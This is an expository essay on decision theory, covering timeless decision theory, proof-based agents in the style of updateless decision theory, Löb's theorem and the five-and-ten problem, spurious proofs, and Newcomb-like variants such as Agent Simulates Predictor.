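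Some readers rejected this distinction. One argued that once the agent knows the moves match, the reason doesn't matter, because only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain possible, and mutual cooperation is better. Another said he would cooperate because this wins if X's move really is tied to his and loses nothing otherwise. An agent that cooperates against the paper would make the predictor's statement false, so it could never hear the statement in that situation. A third reader doubted that nothing would be lost, since such an agent would be choosing not to exist rather than get a poor result.

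The dispute is easier to settle if we specify when the predictor speaks. Suppose that it simulates the agent hearing the announcement and makes the announcement only if the simulated move matches X's. An agent that hears nothing defects. These are its points against three kinds of opponent:

| Response to the announcement | X is paper reading "Cooperate" | X is paper reading "Defect" | X is an exact copy of the agent |
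|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 1 (hears nothing) | 2 |
| Defect | 3 (hears nothing) | 1 | 1 |

The paper reading "Defect" gives 1 point either way, so the reader who thought cooperating was harmless was right about Yudkowsky's own example. But cooperating loses a point when the paper reads "Cooperate" and gains one only against a copy. With these payoffs, after the announcement, an agent should cooperate only if it is more likely to meet a copy than a paper reading "Cooperate". So the reason for the match matters. But the strict rule makes an agent defect against a copy whose program it can't inspect, so the agent gets 1 point instead of 2.

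### Other people's proofs

Drescher doubted that learning mathematics by reasoning differs meaningfully from learning it by observation. Suppose an automatic theorem prover shows on its screen that a conjecture is true. The user learns this only by looking at the screen, although the machine proved it by mathematical reasoning. Drescher thought that an agent should be allowed to use such a result, since otherwise timeless decision theory (TDT) would make even worse errors. For instance, an agent might use a theorem prover to confirm that a predictor's simulator computes the same function as the agent's own algorithm. If the agent had to ignore the result, it would miss the link on which one-boxing depends.

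Yudkowsky could not easily insist on a sharp line here, because he had argued earlier that mental arithmetic is a physical process and that people trust it for the same sort of reason they trust a calculator. His case for TDT had also relied on observation. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, a post from the previous year, he considered an agent that is told its choice correlates with the predictor's past act. The agent has inspected its own source code and found nothing else to explain the correlation, so it should conclude that the choice and the act both depend on the unknown output of its own computation. The strict ban rules out this inference, because it derives a logical link from reported facts about the world. Yudkowsky added that the case is clearest when the predictor has a copy of the agent's program, which is also when a proof is available.

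But if the agent may rely on other people's proofs, Drescher could rebuild his game. The predictor would simulate the whole universe from its laws and starting conditions, and establish that they lead to $1,000,000 being in the box. This is a mathematical fact about the program that the universe runs. The predictor would report it to the agent, who keeps its eyes closed. The agent could then use this proved fact to derive that exactly one of *D* and *E* is true, and the digit would again seem to depend on its choice. More directly, if the universe is a computer, as Drescher suggested, then every observation is the output of a mathematical derivation.

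A rule that sorts knowledge only into proofs and observations can't separate these cases, because the agent reads the result of someone else's derivation both on the theorem prover's screen and in the predictor's report. Yudkowsky's principle can separate them, because the predictor has to run the agent's algorithm to simulate the universe up to the moment when the box is full, whereas a theorem prover can show that two programs agree without running either. Under this principle, the agent may use the theorem prover's result but must set aside the predictor's report.

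To apply the principle, an agent needs to know something about where a result came from. A theorem prover could also find that two programs agree by running both and comparing their outputs. It would display the same result, but its user would be in the same position as the agent with the piece of paper.

### A bad link from mathematics alone

Yudkowsky had challenged Drescher to find an improper link that rested only on mathematical reasoning, without observing something that both computations affect. Drescher's report about the universe was an attempt to do this, but their 2009 exchange already contained a simpler example, which Yudkowsky retold in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*.

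An agent has options A1, A2 and so on, where A1 is worth 1, A2 is worth 2, and so on. The agent works out that A7 is worth 7, and then considers A6. It knows that it always picks an option of the highest value, and that an option worth 7 is available. So if it picks A6, A6 must be worth at least 7, which contradicts A6 being worth 6. The agent found this link between picking A6 and A6's value by reasoning only from its own program, so the proof-only rule admits it.

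TDT blocks it with the operation that Pearl uses for interventions, which cuts the supposed output off from the calculation that would normally produce it. The supposition then affects only what comes after the output and can't revise the calculation's inputs. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Someone who learned that Lee Harvey Oswald had not fired the shots would conclude that somebody else had, but someone who supposes that Oswald had held his fire will usually imagine that Kennedy would have lived. The agent needs the second kind of reasoning about its own choice, and a rule about proofs does not supply it, which is a serious problem for agents that choose by proof search.

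### Calculators that make mistakes

It might seem simpler to forbid the agent to learn any mathematics from physical clues, but this would make it a poor reasoner. Yudkowsky described three unreliable calculators working on the same sum. Two show 17 and one shows 18, and an observer sensibly concludes that the answer is probably 17. Suppose that 17 and 18 are the only candidates and equally likely at first, and that each calculator independently gives the right one 90% of the time. The probability of 17 after seeing the displays is then

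$$\frac{0.9^2 \times 0.1}{0.9^2 \times 0.1 + 0.1^2 \times 0.9} = 0.9$$

The correct answer behaves like a hidden common cause with three imperfect effects. An acceptable rule must let the observer reason backwards from the displays to the answer, but must stop an agent that supposes a different choice from reasoning backwards from a full box to a digit. Yudkowsky set himself both requirements, and they are compatible if the rule restricts suppositions and not beliefs. Someone can then revise a belief about a sum after looking at a display, but should hold the sum fixed when imagining a different display.

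Yudkowsky suspected that his graph, in which one answer affects every calculator's output with some chance of error, was not quite right. A more principled graph might include physical uncertainty about which mathematical fact governs each calculator, since a worn circuit might make a machine compute a different sum correctly. This alternative also helps with Agent X, because an agent that can't inspect X may still give some probability to X running the agent's own algorithm and some to X being a piece of paper. When the agent considers a choice, it can then treat X's move as changing with that choice only in the first case, without having proved that X is a copy.

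Another commenter extended this idea to all uncertainty about mathematics, proposing to replace it with uncertainty about which calculation a machine performs. The observer would know every product, but not which one the calculator on Venus had been asked for. If the observer knew that both machines had the same input, seeing 56,088 on Mars would still reveal the display on Venus. But the probability of 56,088 before anyone looked would depend on which inputs the observer counted as possible. It would be one in ten if only the last digit of 456 were unknown, and one in a thousand if all three digits were. The observer would still have to find probabilities for mathematics, but would do so by choosing which inputs to count as possible.

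### What the rule must already know

Drescher next objected that Yudkowsky's version is circular. The agent must set aside observations that depend on its decision, but it is supposed to use the rule to find out what depends on its decision. Yudkowsky answered with arrows from *C* to *D* and from *D* and *E* to the observed fact *F*. Drescher replied that these arrows could not define dependence, because the agent needed a definition before it could draw them. The original definition also covered only links between computations, so it did not define what it means for a physical fact such as *F* to depend on *C*.

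Yudkowsky then described an arrangement in layers. The agent keeps its mathematical uncertainty in one place, as a web of statements in which inference can run in either direction. It builds its physical uncertainty on top of this, as a causal graph with one-way arrows. In Drescher's game, a supposition passes through the layers like this:

1. The agent supposes that *C* returns "take both" and infers in the mathematical layer that *D* is false.
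2. The result passes down to the physical machine that runs the simulation, which reports "false".
3. The mathematical layer contains no link from *C* to the digit, so the machine that computes the digit reports what it did before.
4. The contents of the box descend from both machines, and the agent recalculates them.

The agent's observation that the box is full stays in the physical layer, where the agent can revise it but can't reason backwards from it to the digit. Yudkowsky admitted that this needs an explicit rule. When the agent compares options, it must keep in the causal graph any mathematical knowledge it gained by observing an effect of its decision, or of anything its decision implies. He hoped this rule was a special case of something more elegant.

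The layers remove the circularity if the agent admits no observations to the mathematical layer. It can then find the consequences of *C* by proof, and their physical effects from what it knows about machines. But Yudkowsky wanted to admit some observations, and then the order of the agent's steps matters. Suppose the agent in Drescher's game learned from a theorem prover that *D* computes the same function as *C*. If it admits the theorem prover's result first, it discovers that the full box is an effect of its decision and sets the box aside. If it first asks which observations are effects of its decision, using only its own proofs, it finds no link between *C* and *D*, and so no reason to exclude either the theorem prover's result or the box. Once it has admitted both, it can derive the digit from its choice, and Drescher's problem returns.

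The two-way web also fits badly with TDT's fix for the A6 mistake. That fix cuts the agent's output off from the calculation that produces it, but a web in which inference runs both ways doesn't put one statement before another. Yudkowsky considered a second decision that follows logically from *C*. He noted that, strictly, denying the second decision should also deny *C*, "except of course" that *C* is the one the agent controls. This exception gives the link a direction, but he did not explain how the agent would find that direction. Drescher asked for a complete statement of the revised theory in one place, and told another reader that neither of Yudkowsky's proposals was yet precise enough to show what the revised TDT would decide in any particular case.

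### A directed graph of mathematical facts

Yudkowsky's other proposal would give the agent a graph of which mathematical facts make others true, with one-way arrows and no loops. Arrows would run from *D* and *E* to *D* ⊕ *E*, as Yudkowsky wanted. The agent would not have to consider how it had learned a fact. A briefing about the universe's program would be harmless, because the arrow would still run from the digit to the contents of the box.

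Drescher asked what "makes true" meant. If it means "logically implies", the graph will have loops, since each of *D*, *E* and *D* ⊕ *E* follows from the other two. Another commenter expected a graph of mathematical facts to be full of loops, and infinite for most interesting theories, and could not see how to define an intervention on it. He also questioned whether Newcomb's problem needed such a graph. Existing methods for causal counterfactuals already merge parts of a graph that are provably the same, and they could treat two copies of a function with the same input as one part. That would tie a simulation to an agent without involving pi.

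Drescher then saw a way to avoid loops. An agent has probabilities for mathematical statements it hasn't settled, and Pearl's methods for recovering a causal graph from probabilities might produce one-way arrows between them. This works for some agents in Drescher's game. Suppose that before looking, the agent thinks it 70% likely that it would take only box B if B were full. Then *D* and *E* are independent in its beliefs, while each correlates with *D* ⊕ *E*, and this pattern identifies *D* ⊕ *E* as the common effect. If the agent instead thinks the two choices equally likely, *D* ⊕ *E* also has a probability of one half and is independent of *E*. Its probabilities alone then don't determine the graph, because they fit equally well with one in which *D* is the effect of *E* and *D* ⊕ *E*. An agent using that graph would hold the full box fixed when it supposed a different *D*, and would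 take both boxes.

Changing *D* can also produce contradictions because, as one commenter pointed out, denying any mathematical truth allows one to derive every statement. If the agent changed *D* from its actual value and applied ordinary logic, it could prove both that the box was full and that it was empty. The graph would have to block most of these inferences while allowing a few. The commenter considered whether the change might instead describe a different system of mathematics, but then the agent would need to know how that system was related to the physical world.

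Drescher wondered why TDT would still be needed if these problems were solved. An agent that could work out what would follow from a false mathematical statement could ask directly whether it would get the million if its algorithm returned "take only box B", without first finding the dependent computations and putting them in a causal graph. Wei Dai replied that this was basically how his first version of updateless decision theory (UDT) worked, with a component he called a mathematical intuition module. In the comments on *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky said that he was splitting that module into a part that invents a causal graph, which was "still magic", and a part that updates the graph by Pearl's method. He accepted that an agent able to simulate everything outside itself might not need the graph. But an agent inside the world can't do this exactly,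 because its circuits affect their surroundings while it is still computing.

### The same restriction on EDT and CDT

The proof-only rule was a repair for TDT, and it would not stop an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) from taking both boxes. EDT makes the same inference as TDT from a full box to a digit of pi. An EDT agent that sees the million and badly wants a zero takes both boxes, because doing so is evidence that the digit is zero. If it could not use the sight of the box to connect its choice with the digit, it would give a zero a probability of 0.1 whichever choice it made, and its wish would no longer affect its decision. But it would still see $1,000,000 in the box, so it would take both for the extra $1,000.

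Its beliefs would also be inconsistent. It would be certain that the box was full, that exactly one of *D* and *E* was true, and that *D* matched its choice. Together, these beliefs imply that a zero has probability 1 given that it takes both boxes, so keeping the probability at 0.1 would break the rules of probability. TDT avoids this problem because it supposes a different output and lets the box be empty in that supposition, whereas EDT has to take everything it knows as given.

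Under the restriction, the EDT agent would one-box only if it ignored the sight of the box altogether. It would then compare about $900,000 with about $101,000 and take only box B. It would also take only box B if it had committed to doing so beforehand. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* reports a suggestion that EDT would make this commitment, but notes that the agent must fully understand the situation and have a chance to commit before it learns what the boxes contain. An agent that first encounters the game with a full box in front of it has had no such chance.

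A general ban on observed links would also change EDT's answers to other problems. In the original Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent may take one box because the predictor has been right 99% of the time. That record is an observation, so without a proof that the predictor runs the agent's algorithm, an agent under the ban would take both boxes. In the smoking lesion problem, it would smoke, because it knows of the link between smoking and the lesion only from observation.

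The restriction has no effect on CDT, which ignores logical links and changes only what the physical act causes. A CDT agent takes both boxes in Drescher's game with or without the restriction. Permission to use the proved links would change CDT, and the commenter's ban gives that permission by adding computations to the graph before tracing causes as usual. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky considered whether a CDT agent would give itself this permission if it could rewrite its own reasoning at seven in the morning. He concluded that it would do so for predictors that its program physically affects after seven, because the change would cause them to treat it better. It would still take both boxes with a predictor that had examined it at six, because the change could not cause any benefit there.

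## What goes wrong when an agent chooses by proofs alone?

In Yudkowsky's A6 example, an agent reasons from its own program to an absurd conclusion about an option it isn't going to take. Timeless decision theory (TDT) avoids this mistake by cutting the agent's output off from the calculation behind it, but this requires a graph, and nobody has a general method for drawing arrows between mathematical facts. A proof-based agent needs no graph. It searches for proofs of what each action would yield and takes the action with the best proved result. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev described such an agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), as a formal version of updateless decision theory (UDT). It handles Newcomb's problem well, but an agent with a slightly different search will take $5 when it could have had $10.

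### Newcomb's problem as a program

Slepnev represents the whole situation as a program, `world()`, which calls the agent's program and returns the agent's payoff. If 1 means taking only box B and 2 means taking both, Newcomb's problem becomes:

```
def world():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0    # the prediction
    if agent() == 1:                          # the actual choice
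        return box_b
    return box_a + box_b
```

The agent can read the source code of both programs, including its own. It works in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. Partly in plain words, its program is:

```
def agent():
    results = []
    for each proof up to a fixed length:
        if it proves "agent() == a implies world() == u":
            add (a, u) to results
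    return the action a with the highest u in results
```

The agent needs two short proofs. The first shows that if `agent()` returns 1, box B holds $1,000,000 and `world()` returns 1,000,000. The second shows that if `agent()` returns 2, box B is empty and `world()` returns 1,000. Neither proof depends on how `agent()` works internally. The agent finds both, returns 1 and gets $1,000,000.

Causal decision theory (CDT) would change the actual choice and leave the prediction alone. A proof can't separate them, because it supposes a value for the function, and that value applies wherever the function appears. If the predictor runs a program in another language, and the agent can prove that this program returns the same value as its own, the derivation just needs one more step. The agent therefore finds its own copies without anyone marking them on a graph. *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010)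 notes that this kind of control is unusual. In an ordinary control problem, the outcome is a function of variables that the controller can set, but `world()` has no parameters, so its output is already determined.

Slepnev argues that the agent can find a proof that taking both boxes yields a billion dollars only if its formal system proves falsehoods. Such a proof might seem easy to find, because the agent returns only one value, so all but one of its suppositions are false, and a false statement implies anything. But a billion would be the best result on the list, so an agent that found the proof would take both boxes. That would make the supposition true, and `world()` would have to return a billion when in fact it returns 1,000.

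The agent can't use this same argument to prove that it will take one box and then derive arbitrary claims about taking two. The argument assumes that the formal system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So although we can see from outside the system that the agent will take one box, the agent can't prove it in time to derive those claims.

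### Good advice that leads to a bad choice

This argument guarantees only that the result the agent acts on comes true. Another commenter showed why that may not be enough once something less strict than proof supplies the agent's beliefs. Suppose that the world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and that an adviser tells the agent:

- If you return 1, the payoff is 1.
- If you return 2, the payoff is 5.

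The agent believes this and returns 2. The first statement is then true because the agent did not return 1, and the second is true because the agent got 5. An adviser can therefore cost the agent $995 without saying anything false.

A natural response is to demand proof of the statement about action 1. But a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that such a statement can sometimes be proved before the agent acts, even though it is true only because of what the agent goes on to do.

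### Löb's theorem and the $10 bill

Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. With □*X* for "*X* is provable", the theorem is

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

A trustworthy system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" only for statements *P* that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because it seems that such a system should accept the claim for every statement.

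The proof uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself: "If *L* is provable, then *P*." Suppose the system can prove □*P* → *P*. Then:

1. If *L* is provable, the system can also prove that *L* is provable, since it can check proofs. From those two facts it can derive *P*. So □*L* implies □*P*, and the system can prove this.
2. Since □*P* implies *P*, the system can prove that □*L* implies *P*.
3. But that is exactly what *L* says, so the system has proved *L*.
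4. It can therefore prove □*L*, and by step 2 it can prove *P*.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, apply the theorem to the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. The world is about as simple as a world can be:

```
def U():
    if A() == 10: return 10
    if A() == 5: return 5
```

Their agent looks for a single proof that compares the two options:

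```
def A():
    search for a long time for a proof of
        "(A() == 5 implies U() == x) and (A() == 10 implies U() == y)"
        with x and y from 0, 5, 10
    if a proof turns up with x > y: return 5
    return 10
```

This looks safe, because the agent takes the $5 only if it has a valid proof that the $5 is better. Now let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". The system can reason as follows:

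1. Suppose *P* is provable. The agent's search will then find a proof with *x* = 5 and *y* = 0, or another proof that favours the $5.
2. So the agent takes the $5.
3. The world then pays $5, which makes the first half of *P* true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" has a false "if" part and is true as well.
5. Hence if *P* is provable, *P* is true.

These steps require only reading the two programs, so the system can prove the conclusion of step 5. It can then prove *P* by Löb's theorem. If the search runs long enough, the agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

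The result is a spurious proof, meaning a valid proof that an action leads to a bad outcome, which holds only because the agent doesn't take that action. The agent has made no logical error, and thinking longer won't help, because the statement it relied on is true. It also never sees what it would have got by taking the $10. Demski and Garrabrant use this case because everything about the world is known and the right answer is obvious, yet a reasonable-looking definition of "what would happen" still gives the wrong one. They say nobody expects a real machine to have trouble choosing between two banknotes.

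Slepnev's 2010 agent would take the $10 here, provided its limit on proof length allowed the easy proof that taking the $10 yields $10. It chooses the action with the highest payoff it has proved. Since it takes the $10, the statement that doing so yields nothing is false, and a system that proves only truths can't prove it. Demski and Garrabrant's agent goes wrong because a single proof that the $10 yields nothing is enough to make it reject the $10.

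### Shorter proofs and a little noise

The agent could consider short proofs first and act on the first results it finds. It would then take the $10 in the five-and-ten problem, where the non-spurious proofs take only a line or two, but in other cases the spurious proofs can be shorter. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger, describes an agent that receives a proof from a separate search program. If the agent finds that the proof is valid and shows some action to be best, it takes that action. Otherwise it works the problem out for itself.

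The world pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. The search program looks for a proof of the statement *X*: "if the agent returns 1, the payoff is 5, and if it doesn't, the payoff is at most 5." If *X* is provable, the search program finds a proof and passes it to the agent, which checks it and returns 1. The payoff is then 5, so *X* is true. By Löb's theorem, *X* is therefore provable, so the agent returns 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

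If a long computation comes before the line that returns 10, a genuine proof that the other action is better has to work through that computation, but the spurious proof doesn't use that line and stays about as short as before. A designer who sensibly tried the actions with the shortest proofs first could build in this failure by accident. If the line after the long computation returned 0 instead of 10, the same spurious reasoning would lead the agent to the right action.

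Demski and Garrabrant argue that the five-and-ten problem can arise even for an agent that is uncertain of its own behaviour. This answers another common suggestion, that no real agent can have such certainty because hardware sometimes fails. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the problem can go through the usual derivation within that 95%. Uncertainty also doesn't make the agent imagine sensible alternatives. In their example, someone nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged his circuits. He expects going right to be a disaster, since he would have to be malfunctioning to do it. He may go left for that reason alone, without ever comparing the two paths.

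Noise can also break the link between the choice and the prediction in Newcomb's problem. A commenter on Slepnev's later work proposed that each copy of the agent should have a small chance of acting at random. Suppose the simulation and the agent each have an independent 1% chance of doing so, and that a random act is equally likely to be either choice. If the program normally returns "both boxes", box B is full only when the simulation takes one box at random, which has a probability of 0.005. If the agent then takes one box by accident, its expected payoff is 0.005 × $1,000,000 = $5,000, against $6,000 for taking both. If the program normally returns "one box", the expected payoffs are $995,000 for one box and $996,000 for both. Taking both looks better by $1,000 in either case, as it does under CDT.

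The calculation would be correct if the two copies always misfired together. But whoever wrote such a world program would have to know where the copies were and connect them to the same source of noise, and the agent was supposed to use proofs to find the copies.

### Taking the action one has proved one will not take

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), in which Slepnev developed an idea that he credits jointly to Vladimir Nesov and himself, adds a peculiar rule at the start of the agent's program:

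```
def agent():
    for each action a:
        if S proves "agent() != a": return a
    for each action a:
        find a u such that S proves "agent() == a implies world() == u"
        if there is none: give up
    return the action with the highest u
```

*S* is the formal system. The first loop makes the agent take any action that it can prove it won't take, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. The agent checks for proofs of any length using a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program will ever stop. This works because a program that searches for a proof stops only if there is one.

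In Newcomb's problem, *S* proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000. Suppose *S* also proved, spuriously, that taking one box yields $42. Both results can be true only if the agent doesn't take one box, so *S* could prove that it doesn't. The first loop would then make the agent take one box, and *S* would have proved something false. So if *S* proves only truths, there can be no such spurious proof. The agent finds one payoff for each action and takes one box.

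The five-and-ten derivation fails at its second step, where the agent takes the $5. If *S* proved that taking the $10 yields nothing, then *S* could combine this with the proof that taking the $10 yields $10 to show that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent would therefore take the $10 and get $10. A proof of *P* would thus make *P* false, so Löb's theorem no longer applies.

Slepnev first wrote that a spurious proof would make *S* inconsistent, then corrected this to "unsound" when a reader objected. A consistent system never proves both a statement and its negation, while a sound one proves only truths. Suppose *S* is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". By Gödel's theorem, *S* is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. But *S* proves that *S* is inconsistent and therefore proves every statement, including "the agent doesn't take one box". From this,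 *S* proves that the first loop makes the agent take one box, and so that the agent doesn't take both. The agent finds this proof, takes both boxes as the rule requires, and leaves with $1,000. So the rule protects an agent whose axioms are true, but it can make an agent with a false axiom do what it has proved it won't do.

The other problem is that the agent needs an oracle, which no computer can provide. An agent with limited time has to choose its proof lengths carefully. Let *N* be the length of the longest proof it considers when it works out payoffs. If two proofs within that limit gave the same action different payoffs, the agent could combine them into a proof, a little longer than 2*N*, that it doesn't take the action. The first loop therefore has to search a little past 2*N*, and *N* has to be large enough to include the genuine proofs. Slepnev disliked such limits because the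 world program doesn't determine them. He called the one in his 2010 algorithm a "magic constant".

In return for these drawbacks, the agent can consider every option coherently. It can suppose that it takes any given action without contradicting *S*, because *S* can't prove that it won't. One commenter first thought that this might solve a long-standing problem about counterpossibles, but later became less impressed. He noted that replacing the agent with an equivalent program that *S* can't analyse would have the same effect, but that this would require first finding every place in the world where the agent occurs.

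The rule also can't evaluate an action whose payoff *S* can't prove, so the program has a line for giving up. A reader suggested counting such actions as worth zero. Slepnev agreed that the agent would then run, but was reluctant to call its choice optimal. He expected this situation to be common in games between players with different programs or payoffs.

### A graph and a proof search

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared the graph and proof approaches in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) and in a shorter conference paper, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015). They wanted a definition of "the best available action" that would apply to any agent in any environment, rather than a practical program, and they concluded that neither approach gives such a definition.

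Their graph version chooses as TDT does, by setting the node for the agent's algorithm. But somebody has to draw the graph from a description of the physical world, and recognise the algorithm even when another machine runs it in disguised form. The graph also has to represent inexact copies. If an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma copies the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the graph should show the opponent's move as depending on both the agent's algorithm and a source of chance. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general way to derive this. They also ask what should happen to an algorithm that correlates with the agent's but doesn't refer to it, such as that of a rival who relies on a rough model of the agent's behaviour.

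Their proof version needs no graph, because the environment is itself a program and a proof can follow the effects of a choice through it. It tries the outcomes from best to worst:

```
def UDT(E, A):
    for each outcome o, from best to worst:
        for each action a:
            if Peano arithmetic proves "A() = a implies E() = o":
                return a
    return the first action
```

Soares and Fallenstein use a case of blackmail to test an agent that chooses by searching for proofs. A researcher has a copy of the agent's original source code and a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He releases the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is released, an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The proof-based agent first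 looks for an action that it can prove leads to the best outcome, in which it loses nothing. It can't prove this of paying, because the researcher releases the virus when he expects the agent to pay. It can prove it of refusing, because the copy that the researcher studies would refuse too, and he then wouldn't release the virus. The agent therefore refuses.

When the algorithm considers its own choice, it also takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem, without a separate rule about actions it has proved it won't take. Suppose it could prove that it wouldn't take a certain action. Since a false statement implies anything, it could also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, so it would return that action or another with the same proved result. If the axioms are sound, the best outcome then really follows. Starting from the top of the list therefore has much the same effect as Slepnev's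 first loop.

The two papers, both citing a 2014 report by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, state this result differently. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* claims that Peano arithmetic can never prove that the algorithm won't choose a given policy. This is too strong. In the five-and-ten problem, if the algorithm tries the $10 first, it immediately finds a proof that the $10 leads to the best outcome and returns it. Peano arithmetic can verify this short run, so it proves that the algorithm doesn't choose the $5. The conference paper correctly states that either the algorithm gets the best outcome or no such proof exists.

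The protection disappears when the algorithm is used to advise another agent. Consider a program that always refuses blackmail. Peano arithmetic can prove that the program never pays, and hence that if it paid, it would lose nothing. If the algorithm tries "pay" first, it then returns paying as the best action for this program. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what the best action is for such a simple program, or for a rock with the name of an action written on it. But they wanted a general definition of the best action, and this one can pick an action simply because the agent never takes it.

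The proof-based algorithm needs a halting oracle, which is arguably forgivable because the algorithm is only a definition. A more serious limitation is that it can recognise a good action only by proving exactly what that action leads to. Such proofs may not exist if the environment involves chance, or if other agents in it are searching for proofs about what the algorithm will recommend. The agent could allow for chance by conditioning on the action instead of proving things about it, but it would then have to condition on actions to which it gives a probability of zero.

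### The same idea in provability logic

*Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2014), also by Slepnev, reduces the idea to a few symbols. It uses provability logic, which studies □ by itself, with "provable" meaning provable in Peano arithmetic. Let the sentence *O* be the outcome the agent wants, and let the agent's action be a sentence *A* that satisfies

$$A \leftrightarrow \Box(A \to O)$$

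So *A* is true if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that *A* would make *O* true. Four simple choices of *O* show how it behaves:

| What *O* says | *A* turns out | *O* turns out |
|---|---|---|
| Something always true | True | True |
| Something always false | False | False |
| *A* | True | True |
| Not *A* | False | True |

*O* is true in every case where it can be. In the last row, for example, *A* is equivalent to "Peano arithmetic proves that *A* is false", which by Löb's theorem is equivalent to "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". Peano arithmetic is consistent, so *A* is false and the outcome "not *A*" is true. The sentences have the truth values that an agent would choose if it could, even though no machine runs and nothing happens in time.

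When there are more than two options, the agent lists every provable statement of the form "this action leads to that outcome" and picks the action whose proved outcome it likes best. In the discussion of the post, Slepnev remarked that the rule about actions the agent proves it won't take was gone, and that he couldn't remember why it had been needed. One commenter said a version with probabilities should keep the rule, because it prevents the agent from having to divide by a zero probability. Another noted that the rule was still implicitly present. If the agent can prove it won't take an action, it can prove that the action leads to any outcome, including the best one, which makes the action attractive. A third corrected the claim that no spurious proofs remain. An agent that provably takes the $10 can also prove that taking the $5 would yield $10, but this does no harm. Another reader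 replied that only the "malignant" spurious proofs have to be eliminated.

Löb's theorem can also help such agents. Suppose that each of two programs in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other cooperates. If each tried to simulate the other, neither would finish. But if "both cooperate" were provable, each program would find its proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. Löb's theorem then implies that the statement is provable, so both programs cooperate. They can do this even if their code differs, unlike programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. The same kind of reasoning leads the five-and-ten agent to a bad choice, but the outcome is good here because the statement made true by its own provability is a favourable one.

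Interest in these constructions continued into the 2020s. A May 2022 post asking for an algorithmic formalization of functional decision theory (FDT) refers readers to the modal version. In February 2023, the post *Threatening to do the impossible* announced a proof-theoretic solution to spurious counterfactuals, and a commenter replied with links to the modal version and the 2011 oracle model.

### An agent that knows too much

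In April 2010 Drescher proposed a variant of Newcomb's problem now known as Agent Simulates Predictor. In *All of Gary_Drescher's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his comments on LessWrong, he says that Wei Dai and others had already discussed versions of the prisoner's dilemma with the same difficulty. In Drescher's problem, the predictor knows which decision theory the agent follows and how much computing power it has, and reasons about the agent in general terms rather than running it in detail. The agent is powerful enough to simulate the predictor completely.

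1. The agent runs the predictor's program and so proves what the prediction is.
2. With the prediction settled, the agent can prove that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one.
3. The agent takes both boxes.
4. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can follow the first three steps in outline. It predicts "both boxes" and leaves box B empty.

The agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent, which couldn't run the predictor but could prove that the prediction would match its choice, would get $1,000,000.

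Peano arithmetic and ZFC make the comparison exact. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves that Peano arithmetic is sound. Suppose the agent searches ZFC proofs up to a length limit, and the predictor searches Peano arithmetic proofs without a limit. Since the agent's search ends, a proof in Peano arithmetic can trace it step by step and show what the agent does. ZFC can prove in a few lines that the predictor will find such a proof and that its prediction will therefore be right. The agent proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000, and takes one box.

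If the systems are swapped, the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to a limit and the agent searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic. Because the agent's search is unlimited, it can trace the predictor's search to its end and prove what box B contains. If the box is full, the agent can prove that taking both yields $1,001,000. If the box is empty, it can prove that taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing. It takes both boxes either way. The predictor can prove this within its limit, so it leaves box B empty and the agent loses the million.

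The agent in the swapped case proves that taking one box yields nothing. It never proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000, even though an agent that reliably took one box would receive that amount. This omission weakens the argument that the agent is right to take both boxes because it has no proof that the predictor's axioms are sound, and so no reason to expect an accurate prediction.

Another defence, made by one of Drescher's correspondents, is that the predictor is in effect a rock, because its prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision. Drescher agreed that it didn't depend on the decision in the sense of "dependency" that UDT then used. But he said they were disputing whether that sense was the right one, and UDT's verdict couldn't settle that. His correspondent answered that the arguments for UDT's notion of dependence might still be good enough to cover this case.

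Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which the same thing happens with a human opponent. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise neither gets anything. The human has heard that the machine is a superb predictor and writes 9. The machine predicts this by simulating the human and writes 1, its best reply. The human gets $9 despite knowing almost nothing about how the machine works.

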